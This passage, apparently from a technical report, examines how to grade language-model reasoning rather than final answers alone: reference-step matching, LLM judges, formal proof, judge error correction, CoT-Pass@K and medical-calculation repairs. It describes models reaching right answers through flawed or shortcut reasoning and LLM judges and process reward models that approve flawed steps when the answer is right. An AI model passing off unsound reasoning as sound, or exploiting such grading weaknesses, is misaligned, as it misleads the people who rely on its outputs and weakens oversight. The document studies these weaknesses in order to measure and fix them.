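Xu and colleagues also report that Grok-4.2 "fully completes" 21.8% of the problems, which appears to mean that no step lost marks. If so, and if this figure covers the same responses as its 33.7% final-answer accuracy, at least 11.9 percentage points of that accuracy came from responses with an imperfect derivation. That is about 35% of its right answers. Some of those imperfections may be small, because the judges can take off half a mark for a partly correct step. The judges may also mark down sound steps.

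This design has no fixed list of steps, so the score depends on how the judge divides the response. A derivation with four steps, two of them wrong, scores 50%. If the model added four trivial, correct steps and the judge counted them, the score would rise to 75%, although the physics would be no better. Missing steps are a problem for the same reason. A judge that grades only the written steps may give full marks to the lines before and after a gap, as with the miracle steps in mathematics.

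HiPhO (2025), a benchmark of 360 problems from recent physics olympiads, scores the answer and the steps separately and keeps the higher score. For example, on a 10-point question, a model with a wrong answer but 6 points' worth of correct steps gets 6, while a model with the right answer gets all 10, even if its steps earn only 2.

HiPhO grades with the olympiads' official marking schemes so that models can be compared with human contestants. Keeping the higher of the final-answer and step scores suits that purpose, because a contestant who slips at the end still gets partial credit, and one who finds the answer by a method missing from the marking scheme loses no marks. But the rule can only raise the final-answer score. A right answer reached by wrong reasoning keeps full credit, so the result cannot show how often this happens. An evaluator who wants to know that should publish the two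 scores separately.

### Running the calculation as code

A model can write its calculation as a program and let a computer run it. This removes multiplication and rounding errors, but it doesn't correct a wrong formula. Running the model's formula from the sodium case gives the same wrong answer, and it doesn't reveal that the model took the sodium value from the wrong hospital admission.

Gull and colleagues offered two models a Python interpreter on 450 of their engineering problems. Claude Sonnet 5 used it on two-thirds of them, and GPT-5.4 mini's correct answers had fewer arithmetic flags with the interpreter available. Neither model's final-answer score or milestone coverage changed by more than 0.05. Claude had little room to improve. Both models could choose when to use the tool, so requiring it might have a larger effect.

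An evaluator can test a formula better by running the code on several sets of inputs. The simple-interest formula passed at 6% over two years. At 10% over five years, again compounded twice a year, an investor who ends with $10,000 has earned $3,860.87 in interest, but the simple formula gives $3,333.33, which is 13.7% too low and fails even FinChain's tolerance. The errors in the sodium formula cancel at only one glucose level, so testing at other levels could reveal them too.

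An evaluator can get some of this benefit without code by asking the same kind of question several times with different numbers. Gull and colleagues used 15 versions of each template. Qwen3-235B scored 89.9% overall but solved all 15 versions of only 51.3% of the templates. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the figures were 98.8% and 90.0%. A failure on one version may come from an arithmetic slip rather than a wrong formula, so someone still has to read the failed solutions. A formula that is wrong only in rare cases, such as one that omits an adjustment for children, will pass unless one of the versions includes such a case.

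### Formal proof

A formal proof is written in a language precise enough for a computer to check every inference. The checker for Lean, a widely used language of this kind, accepts a proof only if each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and results already proved. The proof can take any valid route, and scorers don't have to set a tolerance.

Checking a proof in Lean is the strictest test for a missing step. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's Putnam solution would fail because the proof would have to include the "careful examination" that the solution only mentioned. Lean lets an author mark an unfinished part with a placeholder, so the grader has to reject any proof that contains one. It also has to reject proofs that add their own axioms, since a model could assume the result that way.

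The checker verifies a proof of the formal statement it receives, which may not match the question someone asked. Lean would accept a proof that 127 + 0.016 × 527 = 135.432, because the equation is true. It can catch the error in the sodium answer only if the statement defines corrected sodium by the Hillier equation and includes the patient's real values. A person or another model has to write that definition and check it against the medical source.

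Small choices in the translation can change the meaning. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtracting 100 from 90 gives 0. If someone formalised the Hillier equation with glucose as a natural number, a patient with a glucose of 90 would get a correction of 0 instead of −0.24. All the proofs about the formula could still be valid, even though the formula was wrong.

Formal proof works best for mathematics, where the question is already close to a precise statement. For a calculation from a patient's notes, it can guarantee that the algebra and arithmetic are correct, but not that the model read the notes correctly or chose the right formula, because those steps come before the proof. A valid proof can also be a shortcut, like the search for six consecutive primes.

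### Comparing the designs

The table shows which faults each design can catch when the final answer is within the tolerance, and how each design treats a valid solution that differs from the reference.

| Design | Wrong formula | Wrong input | Wrong arithmetic | Missing step | Valid alternative route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching to reference steps (FinChain, RusFinChain, FinForesight) | If a step's value leaves the tolerance | If a step's value leaves the tolerance | If a step's value leaves the tolerance | Usually, but also penalises harmless omissions | Often marked down |
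| Milestones and recalculation (EngTrace) | If a milestone changes enough | If a milestone changes enough | Usually, if the model shows the calculation | If it contains a milestone | Often marked down |
| Judge grades the model's own steps (PhysElite) | If the judge notices | If the judge notices | If the judge notices | Unreliable | Accepted |
| Higher of answer and step scores (HiPhO) | No | No | No | No | Accepted |
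| Running code once | No | No | Prevents it in the code | No | Accepted |
| Running code on varied inputs | Usually, if the inputs expose the difference | No, if the test supplies the inputs | Prevents it in the code | No | Accepted |
| Formal proof (Lean) | If the statement defines the right formula | If the statement contains the right values | Yes | Yes | Accepted |

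## Testing the judge that grades the steps

Most of these designs use a language model as the judge, at least to check a formula or spot a gap. A judge can miss a flawed step or mark a sound one as flawed. Misses are the greater concern when the final answer is right, because a judge that has the answer, or can work it out, may approve the steps for leading there. Stepwise evaluation would then miss the same flawed reasoning as final-answer scoring while using more computation.

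### Planted flaws behind right answers

In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested judges for this bias. They took school and competition mathematics problems with sound solutions, then damaged either the solution or the question while keeping the original answer. They call the resulting 1,001 items VAIR ("valid answer, invalid reasoning").

| Planted flaw | Items | Example |
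|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | 258 | The question no longer gives the size of a class, but the solution still starts from 24 students |
| Shuffled reasoning | 259 | The solution adds 22 and 11 hours before working out either number |
| Missing reasoning | 228 | The solution goes from 40 miles remaining to 25 miles between two stops, without subtracting the last 15 |
| Circular reasoning | 256 | The solution gives 20 trucks as the answer because no other number would fit the description |

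Nine models graded the solutions from 0 to 3, where 3 meant no flaws. Any grade below 3 for a damaged solution counted as catching the flaw. The models also solved the original problems and graded two control sets, one of sound solutions and one of flawed solutions with wrong answers. For comparison, 195 people each solved three problems and graded nine solutions, all at school level.

| | Solved the problem | Passed a sound solution | Caught a flaw, wrong answer | Caught a flaw, right answer |
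|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models | At least 94.7% | At least 90.5% | At least 97.4% | 25.2% to 83.4% |
| 195 people | 80.8% | 83.1% | 80.3% | 74.5% |

OpenAI's o1 had the lowest detection rate in the last column and Claude Fable 5 the highest. GPT-5 caught 51.6% of the flaws, DeepSeek R1 53.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 78.9%. Newer models generally did better, but even the best gave full marks to one in six flawed solutions.

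Sun and colleagues conclude that people outperform most of the models at this task. The comparison favours people because they graded only school problems, while the models also graded competition problems and did worse on those. People also marked down 16.9% of the sound solutions, while no model marked down more than 9.5%. Claude Fable 5 caught more flaws than people did and raised fewer false alarms.

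People and models differed more clearly in how much a right answer affected their grading. The share of flaws people caught was 5.8 points lower when the answer was right. The drop was at least 14 points for Claude Fable 5 and at least 72 for o1. Some of the drop occurred because the solutions with wrong answers contained more ordinary mistakes, such as miscalculations.

Some of the misses may also reflect a disagreement about standards. Every statement in a shuffled solution can be true, and GPT-5.4 gave one full marks after calling its order "not ideal". That broke the grading instructions, which included a shuffled solution as an example of poor work. The instructions were less clear about missing steps. They mentioned "logical leaps", but none of the six worked examples lost marks for a missing step. All nine models did poorly on missing steps and people were close to chance, so graders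 may have disagreed about how much working a solution needs to show.

### Whether the right answer causes the misses

Sun and colleagues call the problem "answer confirmation bias" and looked for its cause in three ways. First, they had another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, sort the judges' written reasoning into categories. On VAIR items, the judges often solved the problem themselves and then checked that the answers matched. Some overlooked the flaw, while others noticed something odd but excused it. In the cycling problem, DeepSeek R1 noted that the solution never mentioned the last 15 miles, but concluded that the student had "internally used" them. GPT-6 Astra credited the circular solution about trucks with a valid equation that wasn't in it.

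Such excuses mostly disappeared when the answer was wrong. But the sorting was rough, as Claude Haiku's labels matched human labels in 73% of cases for how the judge worked and 75% for how it handled the flaw. Like a solver's, a judge's written reasoning may not describe how it reached its verdict.

Sun and colleagues therefore examined the internal activity of four models whose weights are public. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from that activity, to tell sound solutions from flawed ones. The probe for GPT-oss-20B was right about 89% of the time on new examples of the kind it had trained on, but less than half the time on flawed solutions that the model had wrongly accepted. Sun and colleagues infer that a correct answer corrupts the model's internal representation of the reasoning.

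The probe was trained only on sound solutions that the model had accepted and flawed ones that it had rejected. It could therefore have simply learned to predict the model's verdict instead of the quality of the reasoning, and it would then fail wherever the verdict was wrong. A later probe provides better evidence because its training included flawed solutions that the model had accepted. It recognised 84.0% of the shuffled solutions as flawed, while GPT-oss-20B itself rejected only 22.8%. The model's internal activity therefore contained information about the disorder that its verdicts did not reflect. This is consistent with a bias towards right answers, but also with a model that detects the disorder and treats it as harmless.

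The third test, called patching, changed the judge's internal activity directly. Sun and colleagues took flawed solutions that the judge had accepted and made copies with the answer increased by one. They replaced the judge's activity at the original answer with its activity at the copy's answer. The judge then changed its verdict to "incorrect" in 52.2% to 85.6% of cases, depending on the model.

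This shows that the answer affects the verdict, but any grader should reject a solution with a wrong answer, even if it missed the flaw in the reasoning. In one published example, the patched judge rejects a circular algebra solution because a coefficient should be 21 instead of 22, not because the solution lacks a derivation. Patching therefore does not show that the judge would find the flaw without seeing the answer.

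Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, came closer to testing that. They asked four models to find wrong steps in solutions, with and without the problem's correct answer. Across three groups of errors for each model, the answer made no significant difference in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Withholding the answer therefore does not remove the bias, since a strong judge can work it out and the solution usually includes it anyway. Withholding it is still an easy precaution, and a more useful one if the evaluator also cuts the final answer from the solution.

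### Process reward models

Developers train a process reward model to score the steps of a solution, often so that they can reward another model for good steps. Sun and colleagues tested three of these on VAIR, along with Jev, a model that scores whole solutions. The four caught between 41.6% and 67.8% of the flaws in solutions with right answers, compared with 69.5% to 93.8% in solutions with wrong ones. They caught only 18% to 49% of missing steps.

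The 67.8% figure is for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which rejects a solution if any step scores below 0.5. It also rejected 20.7% of the sound solutions. Its training to score steps therefore did not make it a better judge than the strongest general models.

The way developers label the training data may explain this. To avoid paying people to mark every step, they often have a model continue a partial solution many times, and score the latest step by the share of continuations that reach the right answer. But a model can recover from a wrong step. When Jia and Mu altered a step in grade-school solutions, only 3.9% of a small model's continuations ended in a wrong answer. This method would have given those wrong steps an average score of about 0.96. A step scorer trained on such labels would then have the same weakness as final-answer scoring. Sun and colleagues suggest a similar explanation but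 did not test it.

### Comparing a medical judge with experts

The flaws in VAIR do not include wrong coefficients or misread inputs, which are the errors that matter most in a medical calculation. The closest flaw is a missing premise, where the solution uses a value that the question does not supply. Three of the open models caught between 63.0% and 73.2% of the missing premises.

The judge's task also differs in the medical pipeline, where it compares the model's formula and inputs with a reference. It can therefore detect that 0.016 is not 0.024 without solving the problem. The bias is more dangerous when the judge has no reference for the steps, as in the physics benchmark, where judges grade each model's own derivation. A medical judge needs a separate test on medical errors.

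Wang and colleagues compared their judge with two medical experts and two students from related fields on 46 cases from five calculators. The table shows how often each pair gave the same verdict.

| Step | Judge and expert | Two experts | Expert and student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 90.2% | 84.8% | 72.3% |
| Inputs | 78.3% | 84.8% | 78.1% |
| Arithmetic | 88.1% | 89.1% | 66.6% |
| Final answer | 97.8% | 95.7% | 91.3% |

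The paper says that the judge outperforms all pairs of human annotators except on inputs. That is wrong for arithmetic, where the two experts agreed with each other slightly more often (89.1%) than the judge agreed with them (88.1%). The difference is less than half a case, so the judge and the experts were practically level. The judge's lead on formulas is also small, at about two and a half cases.

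The test was not fully independent either. The annotators' worksheet included the judge's verdicts, which they had to review after marking each solution themselves. The instructions also told them that the final answer had already been checked and that they did not need to apply the rounding rule to it again. The 97.8% agreement on final answers is therefore weak evidence of how well the judge would agree with people working alone.

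Agreement can also look high when a judge is poor at finding errors. Ren and colleagues used a panel of judges to detect shortcuts, and the panel agreed with experts on 75.4% of solutions. A judge that never flagged anything would have agreed on 64.8%, because most of the solutions were clean. In chemistry, the panel agreed with experts on 64.9% of solutions, while flagging nothing would have scored 67.0%. The panel was still more useful than flagging nothing, since it caught 44% of the chemistry shortcuts, but the agreement figure doesn't show this. Wang and colleagues report only agreement, so the misses and false alarms in their grading remain unknown.

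Their judge did worse at naming the type of error. It agreed with the experts less than the students did on all six types they list. Agreement on arithmetic errors was 73.9% for the judge and 95.7% for the students, and on formula errors it was 73.4% and 89.1%. The gap was much smaller for wrong inputs, at 75.0% and 76.1%. The error counts for the Llama model come from this kind of labelling, which is another reason to trust only large changes in them.

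### Different judges, different diagnoses

The choice of judge can also change which step seems to need repair. Wang and colleagues tested their repair system with and without code execution and had three models judge the results.

| Judge | Arithmetic first-error rate, with code | Without code | Conditional correctness of arithmetic, without code |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 3.23% | 31.88% | 76.52% |
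| GPT-4o-mini | 0.85% | 16.95% | 86.95% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.69% | 7.02% | 96.38% |

The main text attributes the DeepSeek figures to DeepSeek-V3 and the appendix to DeepSeek-R1, so it is unclear which version was the judge.

Code reduces the measured rate of arithmetic errors under all three judges, but the rate without code depends heavily on the judge. DeepSeek marked arithmetic as the first error in nearly a third of the failed solutions without code, while GPT-4.1 did so in one in fourteen. A developer with the first result would probably make code execution a priority, while one with the second might work on something else.

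Conditional correctness counts only the solutions that each judge had already passed on formula and inputs. Among these, DeepSeek found faulty arithmetic in 23.5% and GPT-4.1 in 3.6%, so the judges' disagreement over arithmetic is not just a side effect of their verdicts on earlier steps. Recalculating the arithmetic with a program would show whether DeepSeek raised many false alarms or GPT-4.1 missed many errors.

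### Correcting a rate for the judge's mistakes

If an evaluator knows how often a judge misses flaws and raises false alarms, a little algebra can correct the overall rate. Let θ be the true share of flawed solutions, s the share of flawed solutions that the judge catches, and f the share of sound ones that it wrongly flags. The judge then flags a share

p = sθ + f(1 − θ)

of all solutions. Solving for θ gives

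θ = (p − f) / (s − f)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend the formula for language-model judges and add a confidence interval.

The shortcut study supplies all the numbers for an example. Its panel caught 63 of the 103 shortcuts that experts had identified, so s is 0.612. It flagged 32 of 190 clean solutions, so f is 0.168. In the main collection of 3,528 solutions, it flagged 33.2%. The corrected rate is

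(0.332 − 0.168) / (0.612 − 0.168) = 0.369

or about 37%. The method of Lee and colleagues gives a 95% interval of roughly 25% to 48%. The original 33.2% lies well inside it, so this calculation alone cannot show that the panel under-counted.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the expert labels. Running the panel on more solutions would hardly narrow the interval, because the 3,528 solutions contribute about a tenth of the variance. Quadrupling the number of expert labels would reduce the margin of error from about ±12 points to between ±6 and ±7.

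Ren and colleagues call all their shortcut rates "conservative lower bounds", but that is safe only where shortcuts are common enough for misses to outnumber false alarms. The two kinds of mistake balance when

θ = f / (1 − s + f) = 0.168 / 0.557 = 0.302

Below a true rate of about 30%, a panel with these error rates flags too many solutions.

| True share of shortcuts | Share the panel would flag |
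|---|---|
| 0% | 16.8% |
| 10% | 21.3% |
| 20% | 25.7% |
| 30% | 30.1% |
| 40% | 34.6% |
| 50% | 39.0% |

The panel flagged 12.3% of Kimi-K3's solutions and 14.1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, both below the table's rate for a model that takes no shortcuts. Sampling error could explain this for Kimi-K3, and the panel applied a stricter voting rule to Gemini's solutions. If the error rates were the same everywhere, these two figures would be overcounts rather than lower bounds.

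The panel's error rates do seem to change on the easy textbook problems. At a false-alarm rate of 16.8%, it would have flagged about 100 of the 603 easy solutions even if none took a shortcut, but it flagged only 13. False alarms must therefore be much rarer on easy problems, and the "lower bound" claim can hold for low rates only if false alarms fall along with them. But this also means the correction doesn't work for the easy problems, where it would give a shortcut rate of −33%.

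For the hard questions, the claim is more plausible than the interval suggests. Ren and colleagues chose solutions for expert review partly by an earlier judge's verdict, and included more flagged ones than a random sample would. The reviewed set therefore probably had too many clean solutions that look suspicious and too many shortcuts that are easy to spot, which would make both f and s too high. Lowering either one raises the corrected rate above 37%. They also made a correction suited to this kind of sample, using the earlier judge and the three strongest models available at the time. It raised the shortcut rate from 31% to about 37% in mathematics, from 13% to 22% in physics and from 21% to 38% in chemistry.

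### When the correction makes a comparison worse

The judge's error rates can also differ between the models under test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that when they do, using one set of error rates for two models can reverse their ranking.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True share of flawed solutions | 20% | 25% |
| Flaws the judge catches | 60% | 50% |
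| Sound solutions it wrongly flags | 15% | 10% |
| Share it flags | 24% | 20% |
| Corrected with model A's error rates | 20% | 11% |

Model B has more flawed solutions than model A, but the judge flags fewer of model B's solutions. Correcting both results with the judge's error rates on model A's solutions widens the gap, wrongly making model B look even better than model A.

Fiedler found a real case in MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions, where a correction that used the same error rates for both models ranked the worse one first with high confidence. He recommends reporting Youden's index, s − f, separately for each model as a warning sign. The index is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags flawed and sound solutions equally often. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had an index of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's.

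The index also shows how much the correction magnifies errors, because the formula divides by it. For the shortcut panel it is 0.44, so an error of one point in the flagged share becomes 2.3 points in the corrected rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the same formula for a judge that decides whether pairs of comments on scientific papers are similar. That judge correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 different ones, which gives an index of 0.84, so an error of one point becomes only 1.2 points. The paper's correction still relies on the assumption that the error rates also hold for pairs of comments written by two people, which the test set did not include.

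### A procedure for testing a judge

1. **Plant the errors the judge will have to find.** For a medical judge, use Katz's coefficient in a question about Hillier's equation, leave out the "− 100", take a creatinine from the wrong admission or drop the factor for women. Choose the patient's values so that the final answer stays within the tolerance. Add sound solutions, including some that use an unusual method, to measure false alarms.
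2. **Withhold the answer.** Remove the reference answer and the model's final answer before asking the judge about the steps. Grade some of the solutions with the answers visible as well. The difference in detection measures the bias on exactly the same flaws, which the comparisons in VAIR could not do.
3. **Recalculate the arithmetic with code.** One solution in the shortcut study claimed an exhaustive check that a number was prime. The judge accepted this, but an expert found that the number was 23² × 1867. A program would have found it immediately.
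4. **Use several judges.** Choose strong models from different companies, do not let any model grade its own work, and save each verdict separately. On a shared sample from the shortcut study, Gemini and Claude each flagged about 26% of solutions, while GPT-5.2 flagged 46.4%. Voting can moderate one unusually strict judge, but it cannot fix a weakness that all of them share, such as missing steps in VAIR. Adding a weaker judge can also hurt. When Ren and colleagues replaced Claude on the panel with DeepSeek-V3.2 or Qwen3.7-Max, agreement with the experts fell.
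5. **Check natural solutions with experts.** Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. Have two experts mark a random sample without seeing the judge's verdicts, and include solutions that the judge passed. Sample from every model and difficulty level that the final report will compare.
6. **Report misses and false alarms with their counts.** Give them separately for each step and each model, next to both the raw and the corrected rates. The counts matter because small tests leave a lot of room for error. A judge that catches all 30 planted errors could still miss up to about 10% of errors of that kind.

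## Reporting both scores and repairing the errors

### A two-by-two report

An evaluator who has scored both the answers and the steps can report both scores in one small table. In the earlier example of 100 invented solutions to medical calculations, 63 had the right formula, inputs and arithmetic, and 60 of those also had the right answer. Suppose 12 of the other 37 reached the right answer anyway.

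| | Steps sound | Steps unsound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer right | 60 | 12 | 72 |
| Answer wrong | 3 | 25 | 28 |
| Total | 63 | 37 | 100 |

The final-answer score is 72%, but only 60% of the solutions are right throughout. The 12 false positives are one in six of the credited answers. If the judge had looked for shortcuts instead of errors, the 60% would be what Ren and colleagues call derivation-adjusted accuracy.

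A sample of 100 leaves a lot of room for chance, so each figure needs a confidence interval. The Wilson interval works well for percentages from small samples. At the 95% level it gives:

- final-answer score, 72%: from 63% to 80%
- right answer and sound steps, 60%: from 50% to 69%
- false positives among all solutions, 12%: from 7% to 20%
- false positives among credited answers, 17%: from 10% to 27%

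The overlap between the first two intervals doesn't cast doubt on the gap between the scores, because both scores come from the same solutions. The gap consists of the 12 false positives, whose own interval starts at 7%. None of these intervals includes the added uncertainty from the judge's mistakes.

Comparisons between models should also use the same questions. Suppose a second model gets 52 of the 100 questions right throughout. The first model alone succeeds on 14 questions, and the second alone on 6. The exact McNemar test uses only those 20 questions. If the two models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 would occur about 12% of the time, so the eight-point lead could well be chance. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) use both Wilson intervals and McNemar tests. Where they have many solutions to each question, they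 calculate the interval by resampling questions, because 64 attempts at one question are not independent evidence.

The numbers also need the conditions behind them. For the invented example, these might read:

> The tested model answered 100 questions from release 1.2 of the benchmark, writing one step-by-step solution to each with a limit of 16,000 tokens. An answer counts as correct if it falls within the tolerance listed for its question. A program checked the arithmetic. Model X, version Y, checked the formulas and inputs with the final answer hidden. It missed 4 of 30 planted errors and wrongly flagged 2 of 30 sound solutions. It gave a verdict in every case.

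The limit on tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, can matter more than the reasoning. When Taşaltı and colleagues raised the limit for the models under test, the share of questions solved within 64 attempts rose by more than 50 percentage points, because the models no longer ran out of tokens before stating an answer. The judge can run out too. If it judges each solution three times and passes only those with more approvals than rejections, a solution can fail without any rejections because all three judgments ended before a verdict. Evaluators should therefore count missing verdicts separately.

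### Counting only attempts with sound reasoning

The table has one solution per question. Evaluators who sample many solutions per question often report pass@N, also written Pass@K, which rewards lucky guesses more as the number of attempts, K, grows. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proposed CoT-Pass@K, where CoT stands for chain of thought. It counts an attempt only if the answer is right and a judge approves the reasoning. Mang and colleagues use Verified Pass@N, which applies the same rule with a different judge.

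Suppose an evaluator draws n solutions to a question, of which c have the right answer and d have both the right answer and approved reasoning. If C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K solutions out of n, then

Pass@K = 1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K)

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(n − d, K) / C(n, K)

Suppose four of ten solutions to a question have the right answer and one of the ten is approved. There are 120 ways to choose three solutions. Of these, 20 contain no right answer and 84 contain no approved solution. Pass@3 is therefore 83% and CoT-Pass@3 is 30%. The benchmark score is the average over all questions.

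Wen and colleagues compared the Qwen2.5-32B model before and after another team trained it by rewarding correct answers. On Pass@K, the untrained version caught up with the trained one as K grew, and sometimes overtook it. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained version stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, even with 1,024 attempts, so many of the correct answers that the untrained version found only after many attempts were probably guesses.

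A large K magnifies the judge's mistakes as well. Suppose a model has no sound method for a question but reaches the right answer in 1% of its attempts, and the judge misses the flaw in one in five of those. Then 0.2% of all attempts pass wrongly. The chance that at least one of 1,024 attempts passes wrongly is 1 − 0.998¹⁰²⁴, or 87%, and one is enough for the question to count as solved with sound reasoning.

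Taşaltı and colleagues tested how well such judges work by damaging 720 correct solutions to problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese. Three judges accepted 93%, 98% and 90% of the original solutions, and 93%, 98% and 92% after the researchers changed one number midway through each. Deleting the last quarter of the reasoning also made little difference. Two of the judges rejected most solutions with a wrong final answer, but the third, the small DeepSeek model that Wen and colleagues had used, accepted most of them.

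Some of this damage may have been harmless. The solutions came from models that write out their thinking at length, where one odd number can be a slip that changes nothing. Models also often settle on an answer well before they stop writing, so the missing quarter may have held only repeated checks. Neither explanation applies to the wrong answers that the DeepSeek judge accepted.

Pass@K exceeded CoT-Pass@K by an average of 19.7 points on an older generation of models. The difference was 4.1 points on newer models. Taşaltı and colleagues attribute the smaller difference to judges that mostly follow the final answer. But the same judge produced both figures, so it evidently rejects some bad reasoning, and the newer models may reason better. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

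### Whether the steps matter

People who use a model rely on its benchmark score to predict how it will do on new cases. A doctor who asks for a patient's corrected sodium has no answer key, and a wrong formula that gives an acceptable answer for one patient can fail for another. Benchmarks should therefore check the working as well as the answer, even though a good derivation does not make a right number any more useful to the doctor.

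It is unclear how often that happens, because no published study seems to have tested directly whether right answers with unsound steps predict failure when the inputs change. The closest evidence comes from *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), which gave 11 models 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants with small changes that made the usual answer wrong. The best models were almost perfect on the originals and did much worse on the variants, mainly because they repeated the usual solution. This shows that a correct answer can be fragile, but not that reading the original solutions would have revealed which correct answers were.

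The quality of a solution's steps gives some indication of whether its final answer is right. *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* (2025) examined grade-school problem solutions that contained at least one invalid step. Those whose steps were all relevant and coherent were more than twice as likely as the rest to end in the right answer.

A direct test would be fairly easy to run. An evaluator could sort the credited solutions into sound and unsound, give the model the same questions with new patient values, and compare the two groups' failure rates. The new values and the tolerance must be chosen so that wrong formulas produce answers that are marked wrong. The faulty sodium formula, 127 + 0.016 × glucose, stays within 5% of the Hillier equation at every glucose from 100 to about 1,270 mg/dL, so a test with a 5% tolerance would miss the error for most new patients. With a tolerance of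 ±0.5, the formula passes only between about 238 and 362 mg/dL.

A second argument for ignoring the steps is that the model doesn't use them to compute its answer. Claude's addition of 36 and 59 fits that description. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, found that whether a model uses its written steps depends on its training. They trained copies of a small model to solve equations such as −4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122. One copy wrote out the new equation after every operation, and another listed only the operations. They then sometimes replaced the model's next operation with a random one, such as adding 5 to both sides, which changes the later equations but not the value of x.

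When they did this 30% of the time, the copy that listed only operations still gave 428 right answers, while the copy that wrote out its equations gave 190. Without interference, the copy that wrote out its equations was more accurate, and the operations-only copy did no better than a model trained to answer without any steps. A model that works from its written steps therefore gains accuracy from them, but it also carries any error in them into its answer.

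Even steps that the model ignores can mislead a person who reads them to check the answer. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) added a misleading detail to problems from a graduate economics exam, and the models' accuracy fell by about 12 percentage points. Their explanations were still complete and consistent with their answers, and the models rated the altered problems as slightly easier, if anything. A reader who trusts an explanation because it is clear and consistent would have had no warning. To catch the error, the reader needs something outside the solution, such as a verified answer or a second solver. In a medical calculation, the published formula and the patient's notes can serve this purpose.

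The strongest evidence against strict step scores concerns valid but unusual methods. Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026), in *Beyond the Answer Key*, asked three open models to grade solutions to simple equations. Most people would solve 4x + 7 = 2x − 5 by first collecting the terms in x, but one test solution first doubles both sides, giving 8x + 14 = 4x − 10, and then correctly reaches x = −6. The models wrongly rejected between 75.6% and 85.3% of these valid but unusual solutions, compared with 1.7% to 7.8% of standard ones.

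Further training made one of the models, GPT-OSS 20B, more lenient towards both good and bad solutions. It accepted 94.7% of the valid detours, up from 24.4%, but it rejected 56.7% of the unusual solutions with a false step and a right answer, down from 72.0%.

A strict judge can wrongly reject a lot of valid reasoning in mathematics, where a problem may have many correct solutions. The risk is small for a question that asks for the Hillier equation, which has one formula and two inputs, as long as the judge accepts rearrangements and unit changes.

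### Repairs for formulas, arithmetic and inputs

Separate step scores are most useful for fixing a model, because different errors need different repairs. Wang and colleagues built a repair system, MedRaC, that combines two repairs, formula lookup and Python code. They counted the errors of the small Llama 3.1 8B model on the 940 cleaned MedCalc-Bench cases with each repair alone and with both.

| Type of error | No repair | Formula lookup only | Code only | Both (MedRaC) |
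|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or invented formula | 757 | 211 | 776 | 170 |
| Arithmetic | 426 | 318 | 91 | 74 |
| Wrong value taken from the notes | 301 | 213 | 416 | 237 |
| Missing input | 308 | 142 | 430 | 131 |
| Clinical misinterpretation | 305 | 238 | 318 | 223 |

Lookup removes most of the formula errors, and code removes most of the arithmetic errors. With both repairs, wrong values fall by only a fifth. That improvement comes from the lookup, probably because the model can use the formula to identify which values to find. With code alone, wrong values and missing inputs became more common. Some of that rise may be due to judging errors, since Wang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 had trouble assessing Python code.

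They also asked the model to criticise and revise its own solution. Arithmetic errors fell from 426 to 101, but missing inputs rose from 308 to 716, and fewer solutions passed all the checks.

A worked example may correct errors in clinical scores better than MedRaC does. GPT-4o passed 62.2% of those cases when given one example from the same calculator and 51.0% with MedRaC. On equations, MedRaC did better, with 64.4% against 54.2% for the example. A scoring rule gives points for fluid in the abdomen without explaining how to read "diffusely distended", but an example can show how someone turned a patient's notes into points.

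Finding the right formula is the easier part. When Wang and colleagues expanded their library from 55 formulas to 785, it was still among the top two search results for every question. The questions ask for a specific value, and some name the equation, so a vaguer request from a doctor would be a harder test.

Krohn-Grimberghe skipped the search and put the correct calculator's formula or scoring rule in the prompt. This raised the score of the mid-range model, GLM-4.6V, from 51.9% to 81.5%. A related model, GLM-4.7, went from 36.0% to 85.5% on a sample of 275. GLM-4.6V's starting score may be too high for a fair comparison, because the model had access to Python and may have used it without being told to. Adding detailed guidance on how to extract the values and calculate raised GLM-4.6V's score by only half a point.

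These are final-answer scores with the usual 5% tolerance, so they may include false positives. The formulas also came from the benchmark's own code, so a model could have earned credit for repeating a mistake that the code shared with the answer key. Most of the remaining errors were wrong inputs and imprecise arithmetic. Krohn-Grimberghe had forgotten to give the model any help with unit conversion, which may account for some of these errors.

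*Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which programs do all the calculation instead of a language model. GPT-5.5 finds the rules for each of the 55 calculators and writes a program that applies them. The system tests each program on eight solved cases, and GPT-5.5 can revise it up to four times. For each patient, a small Qwen model trained for the task extracts the inputs, and the program calculates the answer. The system answered 86.73% of 1,100 cases correctly. Zhong and colleagues attribute 80 of the 146 failures to extraction and 66 to the programs.

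One extraction error affected the HEART score of a 47-year-old man with diabetes and high blood pressure. He took atorvastatin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, but the model did not infer that he had high cholesterol. It therefore counted two risk factors instead of three and gave a total score of 4 instead of 5.

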